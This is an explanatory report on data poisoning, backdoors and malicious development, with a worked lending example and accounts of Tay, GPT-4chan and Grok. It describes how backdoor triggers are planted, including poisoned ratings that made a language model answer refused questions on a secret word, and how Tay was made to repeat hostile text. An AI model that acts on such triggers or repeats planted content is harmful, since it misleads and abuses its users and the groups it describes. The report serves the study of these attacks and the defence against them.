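# Poisoned training data and malicious development as sources of bias and error in AI systems

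## How bias and error are put into an AI system on purpose

Data poisoning means deliberately adding, changing or removing the examples an artificial intelligence (AI) system learns from, so that the system makes mistakes, favours a chosen answer or treats one group of people worse than another. In malicious development, people who already control a system build or alter it, through its training, internal numbers or standing instructions, so that it harms or misleads the people it serves. Someone may be able to poison data just by publishing a web page, but malicious development requires a developer, supplier or employee.

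*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. NIST defines poisoning broadly, as any interference with a model during its training stage, so the term covers both planted data ("data poisoning") and direct tampering with the model ("model poisoning"). More commonly, the term refers only to planted data. Tampering by whoever trains or supplies the model belongs under malicious development, because the culprits and the evidence against them are different.

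### Learning from examples

To build a spam filter, for example, a developer collects several thousand emails, each labeled "spam" or "not spam". The filter has a list of numbers called weights, perhaps one for each word, and combines them into a probability that a message is spam. The weights start out arbitrary, so the first predictions are bad. A formula called the loss function gives each prediction a penalty, which is larger when the filter gave the correct label a lower probability. The training program adds up the penalties over the whole dataset, works out which small change to each weight would lower the total, makes the changes, and repeats until the total stops falling. Developers train large language models the same way, but with billions of weights. The examples are stretches of text, and the penalty depends on the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a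 word) that came next.

The training program calculates the penalty for each record from its contents and label, without considering who wrote it or why, so it reduces the penalty on a planted example exactly as it does on a genuine one. In 2008, Nelson and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a spam filter by composing spam messages that contained long runs of words common in legitimate mail. After training on these messages, the filter treated everyday words as signs of spam and began to block legitimate email. Because the planted messages were in fact spam, a reviewer who checked only the labels would have found little to object to.

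Even careful checking can miss planted patterns. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that, without some further assumption about the attack, these patterns are indistinguishable from patterns that occur naturally in the data. If every photograph of a cow in a collection also shows grass, a model trained on the collection learns to link grass with cows. If a saboteur puts a sticker on every photograph of one kind, the model learns to link the sticker with that kind in the same way.

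### Who can reach the system, and where

Anyone whose activity ends up in training data can tamper with it, including the users of a service that keeps learning after release. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to change what Gmail's spam filter had learned. Somebody also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal threat-intelligence service misclassify the family. Both appear in the NIST taxonomy's short list of real poisoning attacks. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the list is short because poisoning requires some control over training, which makes it difficult to carry out in the real world.

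Hired annotators, volunteers or another program often label data that someone else supplied. A dishonest annotator can attach wrong labels, which researchers call label flipping. An outsider with no control over the labels can still plant examples that are labeled correctly but cause the model to make errors, which is called clean-label poisoning. In malware detection, for example, anyone may submit a file, but antivirus software labels it.

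Language models are trained in stages, and different people can influence each one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text that the developer has mostly gathered from the web. Hoffmann and colleagues, whom the taxonomy cites, suggested that a model with 520 billion weights might need 11 trillion tokens, far more than any staff could read. Anyone who can write on one of the collected sites can influence this stage. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, so a person who buys one of the listed domains controls what developers later download from it.

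Post-training then turns the model into an assistant, using smaller sets of sample answers and human ratings. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset. Developers may collect these answers and ratings from many people, any of whom could be dishonest. In one experiment in the taxonomy, poisoned ratings trained a model to respond to a secret word by giving answers it would otherwise have refused to give.

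After training, the model is a file of weights. Employees can alter that file, and so can a contractor who trains the model for a customer. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them, change them and offer the result to others. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, that the customer will test a contractor's model on delivery, which would reveal general sabotage but not a hidden fault.

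The system prompt and retrieval are two more ways to introduce bias or error, and neither involves training. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before the user's message. The operator's staff can edit it, and a few sentences there can change every conversation at once. In retrieval, the system fetches documents, such as web pages, when it answers, so anyone who controls a page it fetches can influence the answer. NIST calls this "resource control". Strictly speaking, a false page that reaches a chatbot this way has not poisoned the model, because the weights are unchanged and the influence ends when the system stops fetching the page. But the user gets the same false answer as from a poisoned model, so the two problems are easy to confuse.

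### What the attacker wants

The crudest aim is to make a model do badly at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning because it is meant to make the system unusable. Developers can usually detect it from a sharp fall in ordinary accuracy figures.

Other attackers want to cause one specific error. They might want a detector to classify a particular malicious file as harmless while working normally on everything else. This is called targeted poisoning, and it is hard to detect from the overall accuracy score because so few outputs change.

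A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a word, a visual pattern or a circumstance. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on image classifiers in 2017 by adding a small patch to some of the training images and changing the labels of those images to one they chose. The trained classifier then gave that label to any image with the patch. Ordinary tests miss the fault because their images don't have the patch. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input. This is clearly true of a patch on an image, but it seems less true of a chatbot whose trigger is a topic, because users will bring up the topic themselves.

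Bias is a systematic tilt in a model's outputs for or against a group, a viewpoint or an answer. The NIST index of attacks has no entry called bias, and the closest is subpopulation poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the predictions for everyone who shares certain features and leaves the rest alone. Researchers usually measure such unfairness as a gap between groups, for instance in error rates. The attack requires little knowledge of the model, and the number of poison samples needed is proportional to the size of the group, so smaller groups can be harmed with fewer samples. Cinà and colleagues describe a case outside the laboratory, in which extremists submitted pictures of portable ovens on wheels labelled as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. The attack was clearly hostile to Jews, but the images may have polluted the search index without changing any trained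 model.

A bias towards a viewpoint fits the established categories even less well, because a paragraph about a disputed border has no correct label to compare it with, as a classifier's output does. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) argues more generally that the field's terms, which come from work on classifiers, do not fully suit models that generate text.

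### Poisoning as a two-level problem

Researchers usually write poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, slightly simplified, it is:

$$\max_{P}\; L(V,\theta^{*})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta^{*}\in\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathcal{L}(D\cup P,\;\theta)$$

Here $D$ is the clean training data, $P$ the set of poison samples, $V$ a separate set of clean examples for checking the model, and $\theta$ the weights. The part after "subject to" describes ordinary training, in which the developer finds the weights $\theta^{*}$ with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together, without knowing which records belong to $P$. The part before it describes the attacker's problem, which is to look for the $P$ whose resulting model does worst on the clean examples in $V$. The attacker can typically add only a limited number of samples,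 and sometimes each one must also look plausible.

So the attacker plans around the developer's response. This takes a lot of computation, because scoring a candidate set of poison samples exactly requires training a model on it. For simple models, *Wild Patterns* (2017) describes a shortcut that replaces the training run with the equations its solution must satisfy. The problem is harder for neural networks, and attackers use approximations. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) treats the other poisoning methods as rules of thumb for solving this same problem.

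In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) attacked logistic regression, a simple classifier that works much like the spam filter above, on eight datasets. They fixed the labels of the poison samples in advance and optimised only their contents. With poison equal to 5% of the clean training data, accuracy fell by 26 percentage points on a spam dataset, where 5% meant about 70 poison messages to 1,380 clean ones. It fell by 13 points on a dataset of banknotes and by only 1.4 points on one of breast-cancer biopsies. The share of poisoned data alone is therefore a poor guide to the damage to expect. Costa and colleagues offer some possible reasons for the differences but did not test them.

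An attack could do more damage than these figures show, because the search method is not guaranteed to find the most harmful one. A real attacker might also do less damage, because the attacker in the experiment knew all the clean data and could use combinations of values that no real email or banknote would have.

The same scheme covers the other aims if the attacker maximises a different quantity. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that it extends to targeted attacks and backdoors. To cause a chosen error, the attacker maximises the model's agreement with the wrong answer on a few selected inputs. To bias the model against a group, the attacker would maximise its errors on that group. A backdoor with a fixed trigger requires no optimisation, although Cinà and colleagues warn that such attacks may be less effective and easier to detect.

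### Inherited bias and inputs that fool a finished model

A model can become biased without an attacker. If the recordings used to train a speech recogniser include few people with a certain accent, it will transcribe those people badly. In the formula, this is the inner problem alone, with a skewed $D$ and an empty $P$. The NIST taxonomy excludes such flaws because no adversary is involved. Collecting more representative data helps correct an accidental skew, but a poisoner can contribute to the new data too.

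Poisoning also differs from evasion, in which the attacker alters the input but not the model. Researchers have altered stop signs so that a vision system classified them as speed-limit signs. The system's weights hadn't changed, and it would have classified an unaltered sign correctly. NIST calls such an altered input an adversarial example. "Adversarial training" usually means a defence against evasion, although the name suggests poisoning. The developer generates adversarial examples during training and includes them with their correct labels, so that the model learns to resist them.

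### When the developer is the problem

The formula assumes an honest developer and a hostile outsider. Malicious development drops that assumption, and it covers some very different conduct.

Some builders openly train a bot to abuse people or spread propaganda. There is no hidden purpose to detect, so the dispute is about harm and responsibility. A supplier can also act covertly, delivering a model that does its advertised job but contains a fault the customer does not know about. The supplier can create such a fault without planting data. In one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, the attacker lowers the model's accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating the randomness in the training process. They call protection against this kind of supply-chain tampering "a critical open problem".

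A government or an owner may also bias a model by requiring it to give the approved account of certain subjects, and the engineers who carry this out may see it as routine compliance. Finally, an employee with access to the system prompt or the training run may make an unauthorised change. The company is then responsible for the product, though it is also, in a sense, the victim.

Only some of this counts as an attack under the NIST definitions, in which an integrity violation forces a system to "misperform against its intended objectives". A model that slants its answers because its owner wants it to is meeting its intended objectives, and so is the openly hostile bot. Calling either one malicious is a judgement about harm to its users or the people it describes, rather than about security.

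It is harder to show that someone put a bias or error into an AI system on purpose than to show that it exists. Anyone who can query a model can measure an effect by asking the same question with and without a suspected trigger, or with the names of different groups, and comparing the answers. The model's weights hold no comparable evidence of intent. If a lending model rejects too many applicants from one district, a saboteur may have flipped labels, an annotator may have been careless, or the training data may accurately record past discrimination. If the records are the same, training gives the same result in each case. Some methods, which NIST calls poison forensics, can trace a fault back to particular training samples, but they can't show the motive of whoever made those samples. Establishing motive requires evidence from outside the model, such as access logs, edit histories or internal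 messages, and the company that holds these may have reasons not to share them.

The effect on an AI system may also differ from what people intended. People who fill websites with propaganda may be writing for human readers, but a chatbot can still repeat their claims. Conversely, a group may announce that it is poisoning AI models and have no measurable effect on any of them.

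## Poisoning a classifier so that it disadvantages one group

An attacker who controls a small part of a classifier's training data can make the classifier treat one group of people worse while its overall accuracy hardly changes. A bank or an employer that checks only overall accuracy may not notice, especially if the group is small and so contributes little to the average.

*Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) suggests two motives for such attacks. An attacker might profit from biased decisions about credit or loans, or might want a government agency's model to look unfair so that the public stops trusting it. In the second case, the attacker would welcome an audit that found the bias.

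### Measuring unfairness

Suppose a classifier decides who gets a loan. Let $\hat{Y}=1$ mean that it approves an applicant, $Y=1$ that the applicant would in fact repay, and $G$ the applicant's group. The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=A)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid G=B)\right|$$

The equal opportunity gap is the same difference among only those applicants who deserve approval, here the ones who would repay:

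$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=A)-P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,\,G=B)\right|$$

The demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap can differ for the same classifier. If 80% of group A's applicants and 50% of group B's would repay, a classifier that approves exactly those applicants has a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points and an equal opportunity gap of zero. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021) use both measures in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data* and say that the right choice generally depends on the application. Some researchers use a stricter measure, the equalized odds gap, which is the larger of two differences in approval rates between the groups, one among people who would repay and the other among people who would not.

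An auditor can calculate the demographic parity gap from the decisions alone. To calculate the other gaps, the auditor also needs to know who would have repaid, and an attacker may have falsified that information.

### A constructed example: ten false defaults

A hypothetical lender sorts past borrowers by income band and group, and approves new applicants if at least 60% of past borrowers in the same band and group repaid. One band has 700 records for group A and 100 for group B. In each group 65% repaid, so the lender approves new applicants from both.

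An attacker now adds ten false records of group B borrowers who defaulted. The group's repayment rate falls to 65 out of 110, or 59.1%, so the lender refuses every group B applicant in that band.

The false records make up 1.2% of the data. The lender's rule is correct for 520 of the 800 true records (65%) before the attack and 490 (61.25%) after it. For group B, accuracy falls from 65% to 35%. Within the band, the lender now approves everyone in group A and nobody in group B, so the demographic parity gap and the equal opportunity gap both rise from zero to 100 percentage points.

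The lender could easily attribute a fall of less than four points to a bad year. The error may also last, because a lender can observe repayment only among people it lends to. Group B will produce no new repayments in this band to outweigh the ten false defaults.

The effect in this example is harsher than it would be in most real systems because the lender has a hard cut-off and both groups start just above it. A typical classifier combines many inputs and uses the same weights for everyone, so ten records would usually shift its decisions about only some members of a group.

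### Why small groups are cheap to poison

If a group has $n$ true records, a repayment rate $r$ and an approval threshold $t$, the attacker needs enough false defaults $k$ to bring $nr/(n+k)$ below $t$. That means:

$$k>n\left(\frac{r}{t}-1\right)$$

With the figures above, $k$ must be more than a twelfth of $n$, so shutting out group B takes at least nine false records, and shutting out group A takes at least 59. Refusing everyone in group A would also cut the lender's overall accuracy from 65% to 38.75%, which the lender could hardly miss. An attack on the smaller group therefore needs fewer false records and is less likely to be noticed. Ten false records are a tiny part of the whole dataset, but they are 9% of the lender's data on group B.

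Konstantinov and Lampert prove a more general version of this. In their model, every training record has the same chance of falling under the attacker's control. The attacker knows the training method and the rest of the data, and can replace the controlled records with anything. They show that for some learning problems, no training method can avoid extra unfairness under these conditions, even with unlimited data. This unavoidable unfairness is inversely proportional to the rarer group's share of the data.

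Konstantinov and Lampert also show that the attacker can sometimes force a result that is as accurate as possible but very unfair. They warn that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time, particularly where privacy rules keep group membership out of the system. These worst-case results rule out a training method that is safe on every problem, but they don't show that any particular lender's data is vulnerable.

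A group's size only partly determines how many false records an attacker needs. If 80% of group B's past borrowers had repaid, the attacker would need 34 false records, and if 61% had, only two. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) investigated why some groups are easier targets than others. They trained linear classifiers on artificial datasets and on Adult, a standard dataset of census records. For each of many subgroups, they estimated the smallest number of poison samples that would make the classifier misclassify at least half of the subgroup.

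Almost every subgroup was easy to attack when the two classes overlapped heavily, but a subgroup's position in the data mattered more when the classes were well separated. The best predictor of difficulty was how much the classifier's loss on the clean data would have to rise for it to misclassify the subgroup. Attacks were easy when this extra loss was small. This may partly explain why size matters, since a small group can add only a little to the total loss. In the lending example, refusing group B adds 30 errors on the true records, while refusing group A adds 210.

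Rose and colleagues had less success describing the vulnerable subgroups in everyday terms. Within a hand-picked selection of subgroups, some properties of the people in a subgroup were related to its vulnerability, but these patterns were hard to generalise. A company therefore can't tell just from a list of its customer groups which ones an attacker could most easily harm.

### Early attacks, and models trained to be fair

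Mehrabi and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on fairness, published the same year by Solans, Biggio and Castillo. They tested their own attacks on German credit records, a survey of drug use, and COMPAS, a dataset about defendants in Broward County, Florida, used to predict who will reoffend within two years. They defined the groups by gender in all three datasets.

One of their methods, the influence attack, follows the two-level scheme for poisoning in general but changes what the attacker maximises:

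$$L_{\text{adv}}=\ell_{\text{acc}}+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{fairness}}$$

The first term is the model's ordinary loss. The second measures how closely the model's tendency to decide for or against a person tracks that person's group. A larger $\lambda$ gives more weight to unfairness. Mehrabi and colleagues' other method, the anchoring attack, places poison samples close to genuine records of people from the same group but with the opposite label. It is faster, and they expected it to do less harm to accuracy on real data.

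The influence attack widened the gaps most. An existing attack that aimed only to reduce accuracy did so very effectively but affected fairness much less. A developer who has checked that a model stays accurate under poisoning therefore knows little about whether it stays fair.

Training a model under a fairness constraint, which requires nearly equal error rates across groups, is an obvious defence that can make the effects of poisoning worse. Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) found this in *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*. Their attacker wanted to lower accuracy, and the unfairness was a side effect. In the more restricted version of the attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine records to add, with their labels unchanged, so checking those records one by one would have revealed nothing false.

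Chang and colleagues tested poisoning attacks on COMPAS, with race defining the groups and poison equal to 10% of the clean data. Poisoning widened the equalized odds gap from 21 to 26 points in a model without a fairness constraint, and from 7 to 53 points in a model under an exact constraint. These figures aren't quite a fair comparison, because the attack on the constrained model took the constraint into account. When both models faced the same attack, which targeted only accuracy, the constrained model's gap rose to 27 points, about the same as the unconstrained model's.

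The constraint gives small and large groups equal weight, so each record in a small group has more influence. The most effective attack put most of its poisoned records in the smallest subgroup, Black defendants with the less common outcome. An unconstrained model could treat these records as noise, and it misclassified nearly all of them. The constrained model had to account for them, which reduced its accuracy on white defendants.

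The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the type of model and the constraint. Chang and colleagues had also removed the hardest cases from the clean data, which may have made the effect clearer than it would be in practice. Their results show that a fairness constraint is not a defence against poisoning, but they are a weak argument for dropping such constraints, since the constraint cut the gap by two thirds when there was no attacker.

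### A stronger attack on four kinds of classifier

Chan and Tong (2025), in *Adversarial Bias*, designed an attack that works on more kinds of model. The attacker aims to widen the gap between groups while keeping the victim's model good enough that the victim still deploys it. The attacker has a copy of the training data and can add up to as many records as it already contains. The attacker also trains a stand-in for the victim's model to see which decisions do not yet follow the desired pattern. The victim trains an ordinary classifier with no fairness constraint and includes group membership as an input.

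They first prove a theorem about naive Bayes, a simple classifier that counts how often each feature occurs with each label and multiplies the resulting probabilities. Write $S=1$ for the advantaged group and $S=0$ for the other. Every poison record for a group carries the label that matches it, so the advantaged group always gets the favourable outcome and the other group never does. For a person in group $s$ with features $x_1,\dots,x_K$, the classifier compares the matching label with the opposite one:

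$$\frac{P(Y=s)}{P(Y=1-s)}\times\frac{P(S=s\mid Y=s)}{P(S=s\mid Y=1-s)}\times\prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{P(x_i\mid Y=s)}{P(x_i\mid Y=1-s)}$$

The attacker makes the total number of records with each label equal, which sets the first ratio to 1. The attacker also chooses the poison records' other features so that they carry no information about the label. As more poison records are added, the last product approaches 1 and the middle ratio grows without limit. With enough poison, the classifier's output depends only on group, and the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps both reach their maximum of 100 points.

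The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of poison records and does not say how many would be enough. It also does not guarantee that the classifier stays accurate. Based on the group sizes and outcomes that Chan and Tong list for their training data, a classifier that used only gender would be right about 61.5% of the time on the German credit records, 59% on the drug survey and 51% on COMPAS. Complete unfairness would be hard to hide on COMPAS because the model would be little better than random guessing.

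Chan and Tong tested their attack on these three datasets with four types of classifier and compared it with the anchoring attacks of Mehrabi and colleagues. The table gives the results of Chan and Tong's attack with as many poison records as clean ones. Each cell shows the change in the equalized odds gap, then the change in accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Dataset | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | Nearest neighbours |
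|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | +45.3 / −41.0 | +82.8 / −23.5 | +76.5 / −21.5 | +32.4 / −18.5 |
| Drug survey | +82.5 / −40.5 | +83.4 / −24.4 | +72.9 / −20.5 | +74.9 / −24.9 |
| COMPAS | +77.5 / −41.9 | +77.0 / −28.1 | +77.5 / −30.6 | +15.9 / −4.4 |

The new attack causes more unfairness than the older ones. It raised the gap to its maximum in four of the twelve combinations, while the anchoring attacks never did. The difference was greatest for decision trees. On COMPAS, the anchoring attacks slightly reduced the unfairness of a decision tree, while the new attack increased it by 77.5 points.

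Chan and Tong's attack lowered accuracy by more than 18 points in eleven of the twelve combinations, so it is hard to accept their description of the loss as comparable to that of earlier attacks or only slightly worse. For logistic regression on COMPAS, the best anchoring attack widened the fairness gap by 66.5 points and lowered accuracy by 13.4 points. Chan and Tong's attack widened the gap by about ten points more, but lowered accuracy by more than twice as much. Their description may be more accurate for smaller amounts of poisoned data, but at this level the attack is not stealthy.

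A careless victim might still miss the poisoning. If a lender tests its model on a random sample of the data it collected, half of the test records will carry the attacker's labels, and the model will look more accurate than it is. Chan and Tong did not test models trained under fairness constraints, or a stand-in model that differs from the victim's.

### Exploiting a bias that is already there

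Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, described a way to exploit group differences in a finished model without changing its data or weights. They used a commercial-grade filter from FalconsAI, which labels images as normal or "not safe for work", to sort photographs of faces by ethnicity.

They laid the same mask, a pattern of colour changes, distortions and other alterations, over every photograph before sending it to the filter. A search program tried many masks and kept varying the ones that best separated the groups. With the final mask, the filter tended to label faces from one group normal and faces from the other unsafe, so the label could be used to guess the person's group. In three runs, this method identified Black and white faces correctly 73%, 84% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For gender and for age above or below 25, accuracy was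 only 64% to 66%.

Cerreta and Costa call this a backdoor, with the mask as its trigger, but it is closer to evasion because nobody planted the behaviour and only the input changes. Poisoning makes a system's decisions about a group worse for everyone who relies on it, whereas here the filter works as before for its ordinary users and the attacker can use someone else's system to sort people by ethnicity. Screening the training data for planted records would not help, because there are none.

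It is less certain whether the filter was biased to begin with. In twelve runs, every mask the search found linked white faces with the unsafe label. Cerreta and Costa think this is worth investigating but not enough to prove a bias in the training data. They also made a handwritten-digit classifier tell the letter A from B with 96% accuracy, though it had no demographic bias to exploit. So the mask may need only some consistent difference in how the model responds to two kinds of image.

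The attack would also be difficult to carry out unnoticed. The search can take about 26 million queries, which an operator could limit or detect. Cerreta and Costa ran the filter on their own computer and did not test it with such monitoring in place. Their search also starts from a map of the image regions that most affect the model's output. The standard method for making such maps needs access to the model's internals, although they present the attack as not needing that access.

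### Would an audit by group catch it?

An audit that compared approval rates within the poisoned income band would find the lender's bias at once, but a coarser audit might miss it. Suppose a tenth of each group's applicants fall in that band, and the lender treats the groups alike everywhere else. The demographic parity gap across all applicants is then 10 percentage points, compared with 100 within the band. If the auditor asked about the gap, the lender could point to its records, in which fewer than 60% of group B's borrowers had repaid.

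The attacks by Mehrabi and colleagues and by Chan and Tong widen the gaps that auditors measure, so an audit by gender on clean data should reveal the attacks when their effect is large. Chan and Tong claim secrecy only for cases where nobody monitors the targeted group. An attacker could target a group that the company does not record, or a combination of traits, such as older women in one district.

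In Chang and colleagues' experiments, the training method kept the gap between groups within its limit on the poisoned training set, but the gap was many times larger on clean test data. The models could therefore pass an audit that used the poisoned data. An auditor needs records that the attacker could not have influenced, with outcomes that come from a different source than the training data.

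An ordinary audit of the filter would miss the behaviour that the mask brings out in Cerreta and Costa's attack, because it would use unaltered photographs. It might find the underlying difference between groups, which retraining could reduce if it came from unbalanced data. Cerreta and Costa suggest a further test, which they have not tried, in which the owner applies many systematic changes to the images and looks for consistent shifts between groups.

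All this evidence comes from proofs and laboratory experiments. Mehrabi, Chang, Chan and their colleagues poisoned public datasets themselves, and they describe no attack of this kind on a lending, hiring or court system in use. The closest documented incident is the antisemitic campaign against Google's image search, where the pictures may never have reached a trained model. The lender in the example could recognise a real case only by tracing the ten defaults back to individual loans and finding that it had never made them.

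## How users, training data and staff changes turned Tay, GPT-4chan and Grok hostile

The attacks on lending and court data were laboratory experiments, but three chatbots have produced racist or antisemitic text in public. Microsoft's Tay did so in 2016 after Twitter users set out to provoke it. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a popular YouTube channel, trained GPT-4chan on posts from a hateful forum. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced such text in 2025 after changes to its instructions. Of the three, only GPT-4chan is known to have become hostile through a change to its weights.

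### Tay and the "repeat after me" function

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American, on Twitter and two messaging services on 23 March 2016. Microsoft said it had built Tay from public data, AI and material by staff who included improvisational comedians (Washington Times, 2016). According to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*, Tay also had prepared replies on a few sensitive subjects and posted more than 96,000 tweets in the 16 hours before it went silent. By then it had praised Hitler and denied the Holocaust.

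Trolls may have made Tay hostile simply by telling it what to repeat, rather than by poisoning what it learned from conversations, which is the popular explanation. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog, gives the most detailed timeline, reconstructed from tweets and from posts on /pol/, the politics board of the anonymous forum 4chan. The first thread about Tay appeared there at 11:00. For almost six hours, users baited Tay more or less at random, and the blog found no sign that this had poisoned it. At about 16:50, a Twitter user discovered that Tay would repeat whatever followed the words "repeat after me". Someone posted instructions on /pol/ five minutes later.

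One writer first claimed that Tay had absorbed the text it repeated and reused it in later conversations, which would have been poisoning. He soon withdrew the claim because he could find no evidence of reuse. In his revised account, Tay repeated each text once, and the trolls spread screenshots.

Some offensive tweets don't fit this account. A 2016 press report in the AI Incident Database attributes many of Tay's nastiest tweets to copying but says that others came unprompted. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, for example, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". The blogger thinks Tay clumsily combined related words from a large body of text, which could have happened without trolls. That is plausible, but he had no access to Tay's code. The Washington Times reported that Tay had learned its racism from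 conversations, but did not show how. None of these sources counts the copied and generated tweets separately, so it is unclear how much of the abuse came from learning.

Microsoft had the logs but said little. It blamed a "coordinated attack" on a "specific vulnerability" but did not explain what the vulnerability was (The Next Web, 2016). The company said it had built in filters and tested Tay with a small group of users. The blogger guessed that "repeat after me" was a developers' tool that should have been removed before release. If so, Tay's worst output came more from an ordinary software defect than from machine learning.

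Learning from live conversations can still make a chatbot racist. The same blog quotes a developer whose bot became racist a day or two after he activated it. He checked the logs and traced its anti-Asian remarks to one abusive user. After several months of other conversations, the bot was much better but still made an occasional racist remark. The anecdote is unverified, but the developer had examined his bot's logs, which outsiders could not do for Tay.

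Microsoft put Tay back online on 30 March with new restrictions on racist and sexist remarks. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016) reports that users soon found another gap and Tay began tweeting about smoking drugs in front of the police. Microsoft then made the account private.

### GPT-4chan and the choice of training data

Kilcher made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model, on posts from /pol/, the same board whose users had baited Tay. According to a petition quoted in Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, the data contained more than three million threads. On the model's documentation page, *GPT-4chan*, Kilcher (as ykilcher) wrote that the posts dated from 2016 to 2019 and that the model was "very likely" to produce racist, sexist and antisemitic text. Kilcher had chosen the board knowing what its users wrote, and no outsider had tampered with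 the data.

He then let bots running the model post on /pol/ as if they were human. The Next Web reports that the bots wrote more than 10% of the board's posts in one day. After an upgrade and another day of posting, they had written over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads. Andrey Kurenkov recounts in The Gradient (2022) that many users were confused at first, but the high number of posts gave the bots away.

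Kilcher revealed the experiment in a video on 3 June 2022 and released the model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. His documentation strongly advised against using it in the real world without a good understanding of its behaviour and strict limits on its use, although he had already used it on a public forum.

Kilcher cited the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test made up of questions that many people answer wrongly, as a point in its favour. GPT-4chan scored slightly higher than GPT-J and the larger GPT-3. Fortune (2022) quotes his claim that training on 4chan "measurably leads to a more truthful model".

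Kurenkov points out that all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version. If a question has one true answer and three false ones, guessing scores 25% on average. If one of the false answers is a popular myth, a model trained on many repetitions of the myth will tend to choose it and score less. Further training that makes the model forget the myth raises its score towards 25%, even though it has not learned the true answer. Kurenkov thinks this is the most likely explanation. He also thinks that training on random strings would have raised the score further, but he did not test this.

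GPT-4chan also did better on TruthfulQA when it wrote its own answers. The test counts an answer as truthful if it states nothing false, so an irrelevant reply can pass. Kilcher later argued that he had meant to expose a flawed test. Kurenkov knew of nowhere that Kilcher had presented the result that way, but Fortune reports that Kilcher admitted the test's shortcomings, and *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes him as criticising it. However, the model's documentation page presents the score as a real advantage.

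Many critics of GPT-4chan accepted its training but objected to what its creator, Yannic Kilcher, did with it afterwards. In *Decision to Post*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, KCramer said that building and testing such a model was understandable but letting it publish 30,000 unfiltered posts was not. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and AI safety researcher, replied that Kilcher had experimented on people without their consent, probably including teenagers, and that no ethics board would have allowed it. Oakden-Rayner also wanted access limited to researchers who applied and described their project.

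Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that GPT-4chan had caused and that GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words" could not have caused. He called the project a prank and said that /pol/ users expect both bots and foul language. Kurenkov compared this defense to releasing a malware toolkit and declaring it harmless a few days later because nobody had yet shown any damage. He also argued that a ready-made hateful model saves work for anyone who wants to build a harassment bot. Neither side measured the posts' effect on the board's users.

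KCramer tried GPT-4chan on four harmless tweets, and three of the replies were offensive. One turned a sentence about climate change into an antisemitic conspiracy theory. KCramer estimated from this that perhaps 20,000 of the bots' posts were toxic. Four trials are far too few to support that estimate, but they do show that the model could produce abuse without anyone asking for it.

Hundreds of AI researchers and developers signed the petition condemning the deployment. Dustin Tran of Google Brain also opposed unrestricted deployment, but thought a public letter against one independent researcher was excessive.

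Kilcher denied that he had designed the model to produce harmful content. Kurenkov read the project's public chat and concluded that Kilcher had expected an angry reaction and had originally planned to write a paper. This is consistent with both a wish to provoke and real curiosity.

Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan, then disabled it. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and some had posted copies elsewhere, so Kilcher could no longer recall the weights. A company can withdraw a bad instruction from its own chatbot in minutes.

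### Grok's instructions in February and May 2025

Grok answers questions on X, Elon Musk's social network. In February 2025, users found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction biased Grok in favour of both men but did not make it hostile.

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he blamed an employee who had recently come from OpenAI and had not asked anyone for approval. xAI removed the instruction once users pointed it out, and Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved. The instruction is well documented, but xAI is the only source for who was behind it.

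Babuschkin cited the discovery as proof that keeping the prompt open worked. However, the prompt also contained an instruction never to display it, according to The Decoder's *X chatbot Grok 3 rebels against Musk and Trump* (2025). He said the instruction was only meant to stop Grok from accidentally including the prompt in replies.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. One user asked about a picture of a dog and another about a baseball player, and both received passages about the killing of white farmers. The replies stopped within hours, and many were deleted.

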